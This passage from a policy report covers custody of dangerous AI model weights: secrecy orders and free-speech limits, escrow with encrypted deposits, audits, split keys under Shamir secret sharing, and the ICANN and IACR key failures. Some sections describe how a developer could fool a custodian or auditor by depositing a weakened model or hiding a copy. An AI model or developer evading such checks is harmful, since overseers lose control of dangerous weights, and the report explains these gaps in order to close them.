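| Trigger | A patent application that a defence agency considers harmful to national security | Concern about two papers under review | A government agency learns of a new, unpublicised flaw |
| Holder | The Patent Office and the inventor | The journals, the researchers and everyone who had read the manuscripts | The agency that found the flaw, and others it has told |
| Decision-maker | The defence agency | The journals, on the government's advice, and the Dutch licensing authority | The agencies by agreement, or else the board |
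| Time limit | One year, renewable without limit | None | Days for each early step, then yearly review |
| Appeal | To the Secretary of Commerce | No formal procedure | To senior officials, for agencies only |
| Record | Secret file, public totals | Public recommendations and votes | Secret file, a few public totals |

Secrecy orders formally expire every year but can be renewed for decades. The H5N1 hold had no time limit, yet it ended in months, probably because Fouchier, Kawaoka and the journals all wanted to publish and could make their case in public. An inventor under a secrecy order cannot describe what the dispute is about, and the agency can renew the order with little effort. A software maker likewise cannot object when the government stays silent about a flaw the maker has never heard of.

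### Prior restraint

If the US government wants to impose a hold on people outside government, it must also consider the First Amendment's protection of speech. An order that forbids publication in advance is called a prior restraint, and courts presume that such orders are invalid. The flu board avoided this problem because it only gave advice, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process avoids it because it covers what the government itself knows. Secrecy orders on private inventors do raise the problem, because they forbid people from disclosing their own ideas.

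Courts have hardly considered whether secrecy orders are constitutional. The Damnjanovics argued that theirs violated their freedom of speech, but the Air Force lifted it before the court ruled, so the court held that the injury was over and it could not hear the claim. If an inventor sues while an order is in force, the government can ask the court to exclude evidence or dismiss the case to protect state secrets. Nestor proposes letting inventors bring the claim after the order ends. She accepts that the Invention Secrecy Act as a whole may be constitutional, since some inventions are dangerous enough to justify secrecy.

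In the leading case, from 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court let them publish. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing the government to block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The order did not bind others who knew the secret, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

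Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI. In their view, a scheme to classify AI research would lead to classic prior restraints and would have to meet the 1971 test. They thought that test would be difficult to meet for general AI research because, in September 2025, the government could not point to any destruction that AI had caused. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, so this is a concession from someone who would like courts to uphold such restrictions.

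Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. An appeals court treated the source code, which programmers read and discuss, as speech, but did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The ruling does not bind other courts, but Mark and Scher expect judges to reason similarly about AI, since people write and discuss training algorithms but do not express ideas to one another through a trillion numbers.

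Even if courts protected models as speech, Mark and Scher think the government could require a licence to release them. The licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. None of the holds described so far has all four. The Supreme Court has also accepted restrictions on speech to prevent future harm. In 2010 it upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

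The opposing argument about weights is that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can separate its function from its expression. A rule against releasing a model also affects the people who would have read its answers, and American courts protect listeners as well as speakers. If the government requires safety training before release, that training may also change what the model says about other subjects, because its effects are hard to predict. Researchers also publish weights partly so that others can check their work, much as Bernstein published his program. Mark and Scher reply that a safety rule aims at dangerous conduct and that courts have often upheld limits on what software does, including software for making untraceable guns. Their reply is fairly strong for a model that helps people build biological weapons, but weaker if officials can refuse a licence without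 giving a reason.

The *Progressive* case also offers an argument for restricting research. The judge thought that some information could be destructive enough to kill people and so end their freedom to speak. A working attack on widely used encryption fits this reasoning better than most AI research, because the government could tell a judge which systems would fail. But the government would have to show that the damage was immediate, and a laboratory that wanted to publish would quote the December warning in which the government itself played down the immediate threat. The clearance and review rules that the NSA is reportedly considering could face the same objection if they became compulsory.

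The First Amendment limits the government's power to order companies to keep their findings secret. So far nobody has had to test those limits in court here, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their findings voluntarily, and a company can keep its own discoveries secret for as long as it likes. But if officials ask a company to stay silent and it expects trouble for refusing, a judge might treat the request as an order, though the company would have to sue the government to find out.

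## Escrow with an independent holder

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software worry that the supplier will go bankrupt. They usually receive only object code, and to repair the program they would need the source code, which the supplier keeps to itself. Escrow is a compromise in which the supplier leaves a copy of the source code with an independent agent, who must give it to the customer if certain events occur and must otherwise keep it from everyone. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in a guide to escrow that suppliers are rarely keen on it. They are more likely to agree when they have written the software for a particular customer or expect substantial fees.

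### How software escrow works

Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) is a contract between a depositor that supplies software, a beneficiary that uses it, and an escrow agent. Within 20 business days of signing, the depositor must upload the source code and everything else needed to build the product. It must also provide the passwords, detailed instructions and the names of people who understand the software, and send a new copy after each release. The depositor still owns the material, and the agent promises not to use it.

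The agent then checks that the files open and contain no viruses. Either party can pay for a fuller test, and if the deposit proves incomplete, the depositor has 30 days to replace it. Testing matters because many deposits would otherwise be useless. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that more than 76 per cent of the deposits it analysed were incomplete, and that 92 per cent needed further input from the developer before anyone could compile them. The figures are undated and Iron Mountain sold such tests, but even half that failure rate would be serious.

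The contract lists the events that allow release. They include the depositor's insolvency, the end of its business, and a failure to support the product that it does not correct within ten business days. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The beneficiary sends the agent a sworn or notarised declaration that one of these events has occurred.
2. The agent emails a copy to the depositor, which has ten business days to object. A signed certificate denying the event, or stating that the depositor has put things right, is enough.
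3. If the depositor does not object, the agent releases the deposit within another ten business days, provided someone has paid its fees.
4. If the depositor objects, the agent keeps the deposit until both parties instruct it jointly or an arbitrator decides.

The agent appoints an arbitrator and never judges who is right itself. The arbitrator reads written submissions and decides only whether a release event existed when the depositor objected. If someone sues the agent or threatens to, the agent can hand the deposit to a court's clerk and ask the court to settle the dispute. SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), an older American contract, allows the agent to go to court as soon as the depositor objects.

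### Changing the terms for dangerous weights

Commercial escrow exists to guarantee access, so it favours release by default. Under Escrow London's terms, an email counts as delivered 48 hours after the agent sends it. A depositor whose spam filter catches the email could lose control of its source code in about a month without knowing that anyone had asked for it. This is a reasonable risk for ordinary software, since the customer has a licence and must keep the code confidential. But a custodian of dangerous weights mainly has to refuse access, so most of the terms need to change.

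| Term | Ordinary software escrow | Escrow of dangerous weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Files, with any passwords needed to open them | Encrypted files, with the key held elsewhere |
| Testing | By the agent, on its own servers | By an auditor at the developer's site, before encryption |
| Reason for release | The supplier's insolvency or breach of contract | An order from a named public authority |
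| No reply to a request | The agent releases the deposit | The agent keeps the deposit |
| Joint request by the other parties | The agent releases the deposit | No effect without the authority's order |
| Agent's resignation | On 60 days' notice, for any reason | Only after a successor has taken over |

Escrow agents usually expect to be able to open what they hold. The Danish Technological Institute's *Standard Escrow Agreement* recommends encrypting the deposit but requires the supplier to email the institute the password. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, used a more careful procedure for the records that domain registries must deposit. According to ICANN's *Data Escrow Report* (2007), the agent decrypted each deposit to confirm where it came from, then destroyed the decrypted file so that it could not read the data again. The agent could still copy the file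 before destroying it, so this procedure also depends on the agent's honesty.

An agent holding model weights should never have the decryption key. An auditor could load the model on isolated machines at the developer's site, confirm that it works, and watch the staff encrypt it. The agent would then receive a file that it could not run even if it rented the processors. The key would go to someone else, or to several people who each hold part of it.

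Keeping the encrypted weights and the key with different holders greatly reduces the risk of a leak. Suppose the developer and the agent each face a 3 per cent chance per year that a thief steals what they hold. Over five years, the chance of a usable leak is about 14 per cent if only the developer has the weights, and 26 per cent if the agent also has a usable copy. If one holds only the encrypted weights and the other only the key, the chance is about 2 per cent, because a thief has to rob both. This last figure assumes that the developer has kept no unencrypted copy, and *The Closing Window* (2026) describes verifiable deletion of model weights as an unsolved problem.

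The deposit should also include the software that runs the model and instructions for using it. Iron Mountain found that 38 per cent of the deposits it verified had no configuration or build instructions. A developer that is still in business can supply what is missing, but a release order may come years later, after the company has closed or its engineers have forgotten the details.

California's rules for voting systems are a precedent for release to a public authority. Makers of these systems must deposit their software in a state-approved facility, which gives the Secretary of State direct access to the exact versions in use (California Secretary of State's *Escrow Facility Approval*). One purpose of the escrow is to create a record of every version and every application for access (California Code of Regulations, *Reasons for Placing Source Code into Escrow*). Under a companion rule,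 *Periodic Inspections of Escrow Facilities* (2015), the state inspects these facilities periodically, with or without notice. Apart from direct access, which is too easy for something that can do serious harm, these features would suit AI weights.

An agent would also have to make sure that an order is genuine. Escrow London need not verify signatures and is not liable for acting on a document it reasonably believes to be real. SourceFile's contract treats every employee of the depositor or the beneficiary as authorised to give instructions. A forger could exploit either rule. A custodian of weights should confirm each order through a second channel, then wait before acting on it so that others can challenge it in court. SourceFile already waits five business days after receiving a court order. Before the weights are deposited, the contract has to name the authority whose orders the custodian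 will follow.

The agent's security must at least match the developer's, or thieves will target the agent instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that another party should be able to verify that weights are secure against insiders. Escrow companies are small compared with the most capable state attackers. Escode, one of the largest, has 275 employees and more than 9,000 customers, whereas RAND's example of a top-priority state operation involved 1,000 people. But an agent would only store an encrypted drive, so it would not need as large a security staff as the developer.

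Escrow for dangerous AI artifacts would cost more than escrow companies now charge. At the Danish institute's prices, storing two terabytes costs 12,700 kroner a year, or roughly $2,000, after an opening fee of 22,000 kroner. The institute accepts no liability if the deposit is damaged or destroyed, and caps its liability for wrongful release at 500,000 kroner. Escrow London caps its liability at a year's fees. An escrow agent that pays so little for a mistake has little financial reason to prevent one, and no realistic insurance policy would cover a leak that caused a pandemic. The contract would therefore have to rely on inspections and the power to replace the agent.

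### Choosing the holder

An escrow company is the obvious candidate, but a court-appointed officer, a university, a national laboratory or a foundation could also hold the weights.

| Holder | Independence | Competence | Risk of insolvency | Exposure to court orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow company | Parties pay its fees, and its owner can change | Used to storage and disputed releases, but not to state attackers | Real | High |
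| Court-appointed officer | Strong, while the case lasts | Has to hire technical staff | Low, since the court can appoint a replacement | Answers mainly to the appointing court |
| University | Weaker if developers fund its research | Strong in computing, mixed in physical security | Low | High |
| National laboratory | Weak towards its own government | Strong in both | Very low | Its government may resist disclosure on security grounds |
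| Foundation | Depends on its donors and trustees | Has to build it up | Depends on its endowment | High |

Escrow companies can change hands while they hold deposits. NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business and later sold its own, Escode, to funds managed by the private equity firm TDR Capital (2026). The sale closed on 29 May 2026. There is no sign that the sale harmed any depositor, but a future owner of an escrow company might also have invested in an AI developer. The authority should be able to move the weights before a sale goes through. It should also forbid the escrow agent from doing other business with the developer. Escrow London's terms expressly allow such business.

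A court-appointed officer is harder for the developer to influence, because the court can replace the officer and punish disobedience. But as with sequestration, a court generally needs a dispute before it can appoint anyone, so a developer with no opponent would probably need new legislation to have an officer appointed.

Universities and national laboratories have scientists who can understand what they are holding. The Danish Technological Institute's escrow service suggests that a research organisation can also manage the paperwork. National laboratories have the best record of guarding dangerous secrets, but a government that owns the laboratory may want to use the model. Depositing weights there is close to giving them to the government, which would have the same conflict of interest that the NSA has over weaknesses in encryption.

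A foundation has no shareholders and could make refusing access its sole purpose. It would need an endowment to avoid depending on the developers whose models it held. If guards, staff and inspections cost $5 million a year, for example, it would need about $125 million at a 4 per cent return. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, but a company that funded the endowment could not also be allowed to choose the trustees.

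None of these holders is good at everything, but their weaknesses matter less if no one holds both the weights and the key. A national laboratory could store the encrypted weights while a foundation or a court officer kept the key. The government would then provide the most secure storage without being able to decrypt the weights alone.

The same separation helps with court orders. Someone who obtained encrypted weights through a lawsuit could not use them without a second order against whoever held the key. The Danish agreement allows the institute to disclose information when any public authority requires it. An ICANN escrow clause reproduced by Law Insider, a database of contracts, is better because it requires the agent to promptly tell the registry if a court demands the deposit.

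The escrow contract should have a separate clause on insolvency, because if the escrow company fails, its administrators might return the weights to the developer, which still owns them. Escrow London can cancel the contract if nobody pays the fees, and it can delete the deposit if the depositor does not collect it within 60 days. The agent should therefore be paid several years' fees in advance, and the contract should name a successor.

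### Checking the deposit

A published hash can show that a file has not changed, but not that the escrow agent still has it. An agent could delete the weights on the first day and repeat the published hash every year.

Cryptographers have a better test for this, called a proof of retrievability. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, defined it as a short proof that the holder keeps enough of a file for the user to recover all of it. In a common version, the depositor divides the encrypted file into blocks and attaches a secret tag to each. An inspector later picks some blocks at random, and the holder has to send back an answer that it can calculate only from those blocks and their tags. If the holder has lost a fraction f of the blocks, a check of c blocks detects the loss with probability

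1 − (1 − f)^c.

If 1 per cent of the blocks are missing, a check of 460 blocks detects the loss about 99 per cent of the time. With four-kilobyte blocks, the holder reads less than two megabytes of a two-terabyte file. A smaller loss may escape detection, so before depositing the file, the depositor adds enough redundant data to rebuild it if a few blocks are missing.

The proof can miss three problems. A thief may have copied the file. The key holder may have lost the key, leaving an encrypted file that passes every check but that nobody can use. The file may also have been the wrong one from the start. A developer could deposit two terabytes of zeros, or an older and weaker model, and the agent would pass every check by keeping the deposit intact.

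To rule this out, an auditor has to examine the model before encryption. The auditor can run it on tests that the developer's staff have already used and compare the scores. The auditor then records the hashes of the weights and the encrypted file, which will differ, and signs a statement that the encrypted file contains those weights.

An auditor can test a model without taking a copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the British government's AI institute and the non-profit OpenMined. They put one of Anthropic's models and the institute's confidential biology questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Each side could approve or refuse every computation. After set-up, the evaluation took less than two hours. The largest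 models would need a bigger system.

A developer could still deceive the holder by depositing a weakened version of the model that scores well on the agreed tests. Records from training would make this harder. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that developers publish fingerprints of the model's parameters and training data during training, so that a verifier can later link a saved model to the run that produced it. The developer has to start publishing them before it knows whether the model will be dangerous, so the method works best if every large training run uses it.

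If a model already has users, the auditor can check that the deposit is the model they use. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and keeps a record of each answer, at most about a kilobyte for each word or part of a word. An auditor submits questions like any other customer, then demands proof that the answers came from the model with that hash. If the deposit had the same hash, it would be the model that people had been using. Many of the models that most need custody are never released, so the developer would have to let the auditor query them internally.

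### Leaving the weights with the developer

Under a 2026 proposal, the developer would keep its retired models instead of using an escrow agent. It would regularly post proofs of retrievability, which anyone could check against a fingerprint registered when it archived the file. Storage would cost an estimated $10,000 for 30 years. By the proposal's own account, an outside auditor would have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to a real model. The proposal still describes this method as strictly safer than escrow, because it never creates another copy.

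Ordinary escrow does give the agent an additional copy, because the supplier keeps its own and goes on selling the product. If a developer would keep the weights anyway and the only worry is that it might secretly delete them, posting proofs that it still has them is probably the better choice.

But the method is not "strictly safer", which would require it to be at least as safe in every respect. Outsiders learn from a missed proof that the weights may be gone, but by then it's too late to recover them, whereas an agent would have a second copy. The proofs also do not stop the developer from running the model, or help an authority if the developer refuses its order to hand over the weights. Producing each proof requires reading the stored file, so a drive that is otherwise disconnected needs a carefully controlled way to send out the answers.

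The proposal was meant to reassure people, and perhaps the models themselves, that developers had kept old models. That the developer still has the weights does not matter much for that purpose, but it matters a great deal if the model is dangerous. *The Closing Window* notes that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware far more easily than an outsider, and recommends monitoring what the developer runs as well as guarding against theft.

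A middle course would leave the encrypted weights with the developer and give the key to an independent holder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can test the model on approved machines, but nobody can run it elsewhere until an oversight body grants a key. This creates no additional usable copy of the weights and lets an outsider veto release. As the proposal admits, it does not prevent misuse inside the company after training, because machines approved for testing can do other work too. To prevent that, the key holder would also have to lock the approved machines after testing.

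### The Clipper chip

Key escrow, which means giving a key to a third party, was the subject of a long political fight in the 1990s. The fight began with the Clipper chip, a device the US government proposed for encrypting telephone calls.

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how the Clipper chip's escrow system worked. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two agencies each held one share of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, the key for that call encrypted under the permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. Police intercepting a call could give the serial number to the two agencies, combine their shares and recover the key for the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a field with a valid checksum.

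Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, tested this in 1994 on a card the NSA had given him. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random fields until the other chip accepted one. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the field would be useless to the police. That June, NIST (1994) insisted that the technology met its basic design objective. But buyers were unenthusiastic, and only AT&T ever sold a full product based on the system. Clipper was effectively defunct by 1996, and the government had abandoned key escrow in general by 2000.

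Blaze thinks the Clipper chip would have failed even without the flaw. The database of keys was an attractive target, and customers had to buy special hardware when encryption in software was becoming almost free.

When British and American officials revived the idea, 15 computer scientists, including Blaze, repeated the objections in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper argued that stored keys would attract thieves, since anyone who stole them could read everything the police could. A dishonest employee could also abuse them. Authorised access had already been abused in Greece, where for ten months in 2004 and 2005 unknown people used the wiretapping system in a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister.

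These objections also apply to an agent that stores models for several developers, because a burglar could steal all of them at once. A dishonest employee is just as dangerous. The agent should use a separate key for each model and store the keys apart from the weights.

Blaze found that the receiving chip checked only whether the field looked valid, not whether it contained the right key. An escrow agent that checks only the hash of an encrypted deposit likewise cannot confirm that it contains the right model, so the auditor has to see the model first. Critics of Clipper also asked why criminals would use encryption that the government could read. Similarly, a developer that wants to keep using its model can deposit one copy and hide another.

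The other objections apply much less to model weights. The police wanted fast access at any time, so the agencies could not practically keep the keys offline or divide them among many holders. A release order for weights can wait for days, which leaves time to open a vault and gather several people. Abelson and colleagues also worried about complexity, because key escrow would have had to work secretly across millions of devices and thousands of police forces. An agent for AI models might hold a few dozen files and open one every few years, in front of witnesses.

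The objection that key escrow exposes old messages applies only partly to weights in custody. Modern messaging systems discard each key after use, so a later theft exposes little, but key escrow would have required someone to keep the keys for years. Weights in custody have to remain readable, so someone has to keep their key anyway. Changing that key does not protect a copy of the encrypted file that a thief has already made, because the old key will still open it. The key holder therefore has to destroy old keys as carefully as it guards the current one.

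Abelson and colleagues considered national jurisdiction the greatest obstacle. They doubted that German or French organisations would use a system that gave the US government their keys, and asked whether the US and Chinese governments could ever accept the same escrow agent. For model weights, an American agent could serve American developers under American law, but it would do little to reassure other governments, because the model and its key would remain within reach of American courts.

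## Keys split among several holders

A sole holder of a decryption key can lose it, sell it or be forced to surrender it to a court. Split-key custody avoids this dependence on one holder. The depositor encrypts the artifact and divides the key among n holders under a k-of-n threshold, so that any k of them can open the artifact together but fewer than k cannot. Only the key needs dividing, and the weights stay in one encrypted file.

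### Secret sharing

Cutting a key into pieces and giving one to each holder protects poorly against both theft and loss. If eight people each hold an eighth of a 256-bit key, a thief with seven pieces has only 32 bits left to guess, or about four billion possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. If three holders lose their pieces, the other five cannot feasibly guess the 96 missing bits.

In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, called secret sharing, which hides the key in the equation of a line or curve. The small example here uses a 2-of-3 threshold and arithmetic modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder, so 21 becomes 4.

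1. The secret is 11. The person who divides it, called the dealer, picks a random number, say 5, and forms the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.
2. The dealer gives each holder another point on the line. The first gets f(1) = 16, the second gets f(2) = 21, which becomes 4, and the third gets f(3) = 26, which becomes 9.
3. The dealer destroys the secret and the equation.
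4. Any two holders can later work out the line, because two points determine it. The first two calculate 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. The second and third calculate 3 × 4 − 2 × 9 = −6, which is also 11.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Suppose a thief steals the first share, 16. If the secret were 0, the dealer's random number would have been 16. If the secret were 1, it would have been 15, and so on through all 17 possible secrets. Each secret fits exactly one random number, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any of them, so the thief cannot narrow down the secret, even with unlimited computing power.

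For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve with k − 1 random numbers, where s is the secret:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

Any k points determine this curve, but k − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well. To divide a real 256-bit key, the dealer replaces 17 with a prime larger than 2^256. Each share is then about as long as the key and fits on a slip of paper.

The method depends on an honest dealer, who briefly knows the whole key. A sealed machine can act as the dealer and then erase its memory. The method also depends on honest holders. If the second holder contributes 7 instead of 4, the calculation gives 25, or 8 modulo 17, and the error can't be detected from the arithmetic. The dealer can make a false share detectable by publishing a hash of each share at the start. The hashes are safe to publish because nobody can guess a random 256-bit number from its hash.

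### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold protects against leaks and a low one against loss, so the first two of the five tests pull in opposite directions. Let p be the chance that a thief obtains a given share during the year, and q the chance that its holder loses it. If the shares fail independently, the binomial formula gives both risks. The thief succeeds with at least k shares:

P(compromise) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

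The holders lose the key if more than n − k shares disappear:

P(loss) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to n.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i shares out of n. With five holders and a 5 per cent chance of each event per share, the yearly risks are as follows.

| Threshold | Compromise | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
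| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A person who holds the whole key might have a 5 per cent chance of losing it and a 5 per cent chance of having it stolen. With a 3-of-5 threshold, the key is split among five people and any three can rebuild it. If the five are equally careful and each loss or theft is independent of the others, this reduces both risks by a factor of more than 40. A thief who rebuilds the key also has to steal the encrypted file.

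These figures cover one year, but custody may last longer. If nobody checks the shares for five years, each share has a 22.6 per cent chance of being lost, and a key with a 3-of-5 threshold has about an 8 per cent chance of being lost. If the holders check every year and replace any missing shares, the risk of losing the key over five years is about 0.6 per cent.

Stolen shares accumulate in the same way, and they are harder to notice because the thief may have copied a share and left the original in place. To limit this risk, the holders can regularly change their shares without changing the key. In the example, they could add a random line whose value at zero is 0, such as 3x. The new line is 11 + 8x, and the shares become 2, 10 and 1. The first two still give 2 × 2 − 10 = −6, or 11. But a thief who stole the first share before the change and the second one after it gets 2 × 16 − 10 = 22,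 or 5, instead of 11. The encrypted weights do not change, so nobody has to open them. The holders have to destroy their old shares, because any two of those still reveal the key.

### Independence

The formulas assume that one theft makes another no more likely, which is optimistic. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of an event that exposes every share at once, such as a flaw in software that all the holders use. With a 3-of-5 threshold, the risk of compromise is then

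0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%,

nearly ten times as high as before. Adding holders barely helps. With nine holders and a threshold of five, the risk is still 1.0 per cent. Halving the chance of the common event reduces it to about 0.6 per cent with the original five.

The holders' independence matters more than their number. Five employees of one company who store their shares on the same brand of device provide little more security than one holder. It is much harder to rob five people at once if they have different employers, devices and buildings, and it would help if some of them kept their share on paper.

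Key holders who all live in one country have to obey the same courts, so one government could also put pressure on all of them at once. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, no government should have power over more than two holders. With this limit, a government can't assemble the key by ordering its residents to hand over their shares, or block a valid release, since blocking takes three refusals.

### The unilateralist's curse

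The holders of a dangerous thing may also disagree about whether to release it. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone, and is also the one most likely to have overestimated its benefits. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

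The effect can occur even when every holder has good motives and ordinary judgement. Suppose that releasing an artifact would be wrong, and that each of five holders has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly favouring it. If any one holder can release it, the chance of a wrongful release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If three must agree, the chance is 0.9 per cent.

Anyone who understands a recipe can publish it, even if the notes are encrypted and the key is divided. When each member of a group can act alone like this, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each person becomes less willing to do so. The group might vote, or someone who disagrees with everyone else might treat that as evidence of being wrong. The principle relies on self-restraint, unlike a divided key, which makes it impossible for one holder to act alone.

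A high threshold lets a minority of holders mistakenly block a release that would be right, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly opposing such a release, a 5-of-5 rule blocks it 41 per cent of the time, a 4-of-5 rule 8 per cent and a 3-of-5 rule 0.9 per cent.

In the earlier worked example, release is right with probability 0.6, a wrongful release causes a loss of 400, and a wrongful refusal forfeits a benefit of 90. The average loss from the holders' mistakes is then 65.5 for a threshold of one, 13.1 for two, 1.8 for three, 4.5 for four and 22.1 for five. A simple majority is best, even though a wrongful release causes more than four times the loss of a wrongful refusal. A threshold of four is better if the loss from a wrongful refusal is below about 30, as it might be if the holders could reconsider within a few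 months.

Strictly, key holders in interim custody should only confirm that the release order is genuine and comes from the right authority, not judge whether release is wise. The same arithmetic applies whether they are checking for a forged order or a bad idea. But holders will probably have opinions about a dangerous artifact, and some will refuse an order they think is disastrous.

A holder's refusal is easier to deal with when the threshold is below the number of holders. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the other four can replace the person who refuses by dividing the key again among a new group. They cannot do this under a 5-of-5 rule, because they would need the missing share. Replacing holders does not help if the authorities that issue the orders are deadlocked.

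### ICANN's key ceremonies

The best-documented system of this kind protects the domain name system, which converts internet names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts with the root key signing key, which ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* calls "a kind of master key". ICANN normally uses this key every three months, at a ceremony that produces enough signatures for the next quarter.

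The key sits inside a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and performs calculations with them internally. The device destroys its contents if someone tries to open it, according to a presentation by RIPE NCC (2020). Turning it on requires three of seven smart cards, each of which belongs to a different outside volunteer, called a crypto officer. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the ICANN department in charge of the key, requires these officers to come from separate organisations and have no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that signs the root's records from day to day. The policy also publishes the PIN, which is 11223344 for every card, so security depends on who has access to the cards. The officers keep the keys to the safe deposit boxes where the cards are stored.

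The backup arrangement is closer to what AI weights would need. ICANN keeps encrypted copies of the signing key at two sites, in California and Virginia. A second key decrypts them, and ICANN has divided it among seven outsiders so that any five can rebuild it. If each share had a 5 per cent chance per year of being compromised and the same chance of being lost, the second key would have a 0.0006 per cent chance of being compromised and a 0.4 per cent chance of being lost. Putting secrecy ahead of availability makes sense here, because the backup matters only if the working devices also fail. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share.

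ICANN must also treat a new key as compromised, and never put it into use, if it loses track of any backup on the way to a site. A custodian of weights could follow a similar rule by delivering the key shares first and encrypting the weights only after every share has arrived. If a share goes missing, the custodian can throw away the key and start again with little extra work.

In February 2020 the system failed because of an ordinary equipment fault. On the 11th, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault in a mechanism protecting one of the safes. According to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), the contents were not at risk, but staff could not reach them. Kim Davies, who runs the department, told a mailing list on the 15th that staff had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock (Davies (2020), in *Root KSK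 Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). The ceremony went ahead that night.

ICANN's own review (2020) put the delay at four days. ICANN had worried that too few key holders would still be there, since they had travelled from around the world and had flights home. Internet users noticed nothing, because the signatures from the previous ceremony were still valid and the Virginia site was available as a replacement. Both precautions would be useful to a custodian of weights, who should plan for equipment failures such as a broken lock as well as for espionage.

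The pandemic was a harder test because by March 2020 the officers could not safely travel to the April ceremony. Davies asked a mailing list about having them send in their keys or drilling open their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the cards without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN decided against drilling after its trouble with the safe in February. Four officers sent their keys to ICANN and IANA staff, who stood in for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The staff signed for three quarters at once (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020) so that nobody would need to meet again for some time.

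There is no sign that anyone misused the key. ICANN discussed the plan openly beforehand and broadcast the ceremony live. But for one day the organisation that the outsiders were supposed to check had enough of their credentials to operate the device without them. An emergency procedure for AI weights should name substitutes in advance who are as independent of the developer and the government as the people they replace.

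The system has continued to work. ICANN switched to a new root key in October 2026 and announced four days later that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. It will revoke the old key in January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

This record is encouraging, but ICANN's task is easier in two ways. ICANN uses its key regularly, so it discovers faulty locks and absent officers within months. A custodian might leave a model untouched for years, and would need to rehearse with a harmless file to find such problems. ICANN can also replace a stolen key. Engineers could distribute a new one, with a good deal of disruption, and the stolen key would become useless, whereas stolen model weights would keep working.

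### The IACR election

Even experts can lose a key. From 17 October to 16 November 2025, members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the leading academic society for cryptographers, voted online for directors and officers. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and three trustees from the election committee each held a private key. All three had to take part in decrypting the result, so that no two of them could secretly read individual votes.

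Two of the three election trustees used their keys. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his, which the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). Nobody could decrypt the result without it, so IACR cancelled the election and held it again from 21 November to 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee, and another cryptographer, Michel Abdalla, replaced him.

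A 3-of-3 rule fails if any one key is lost. If each key independently has a 5 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of failure is 14 per cent. For the new vote, IACR adopted a 2-of-3 threshold, which lowers that chance to 0.7 per cent under the same assumption. It also promised clearer written procedures for the trustees.

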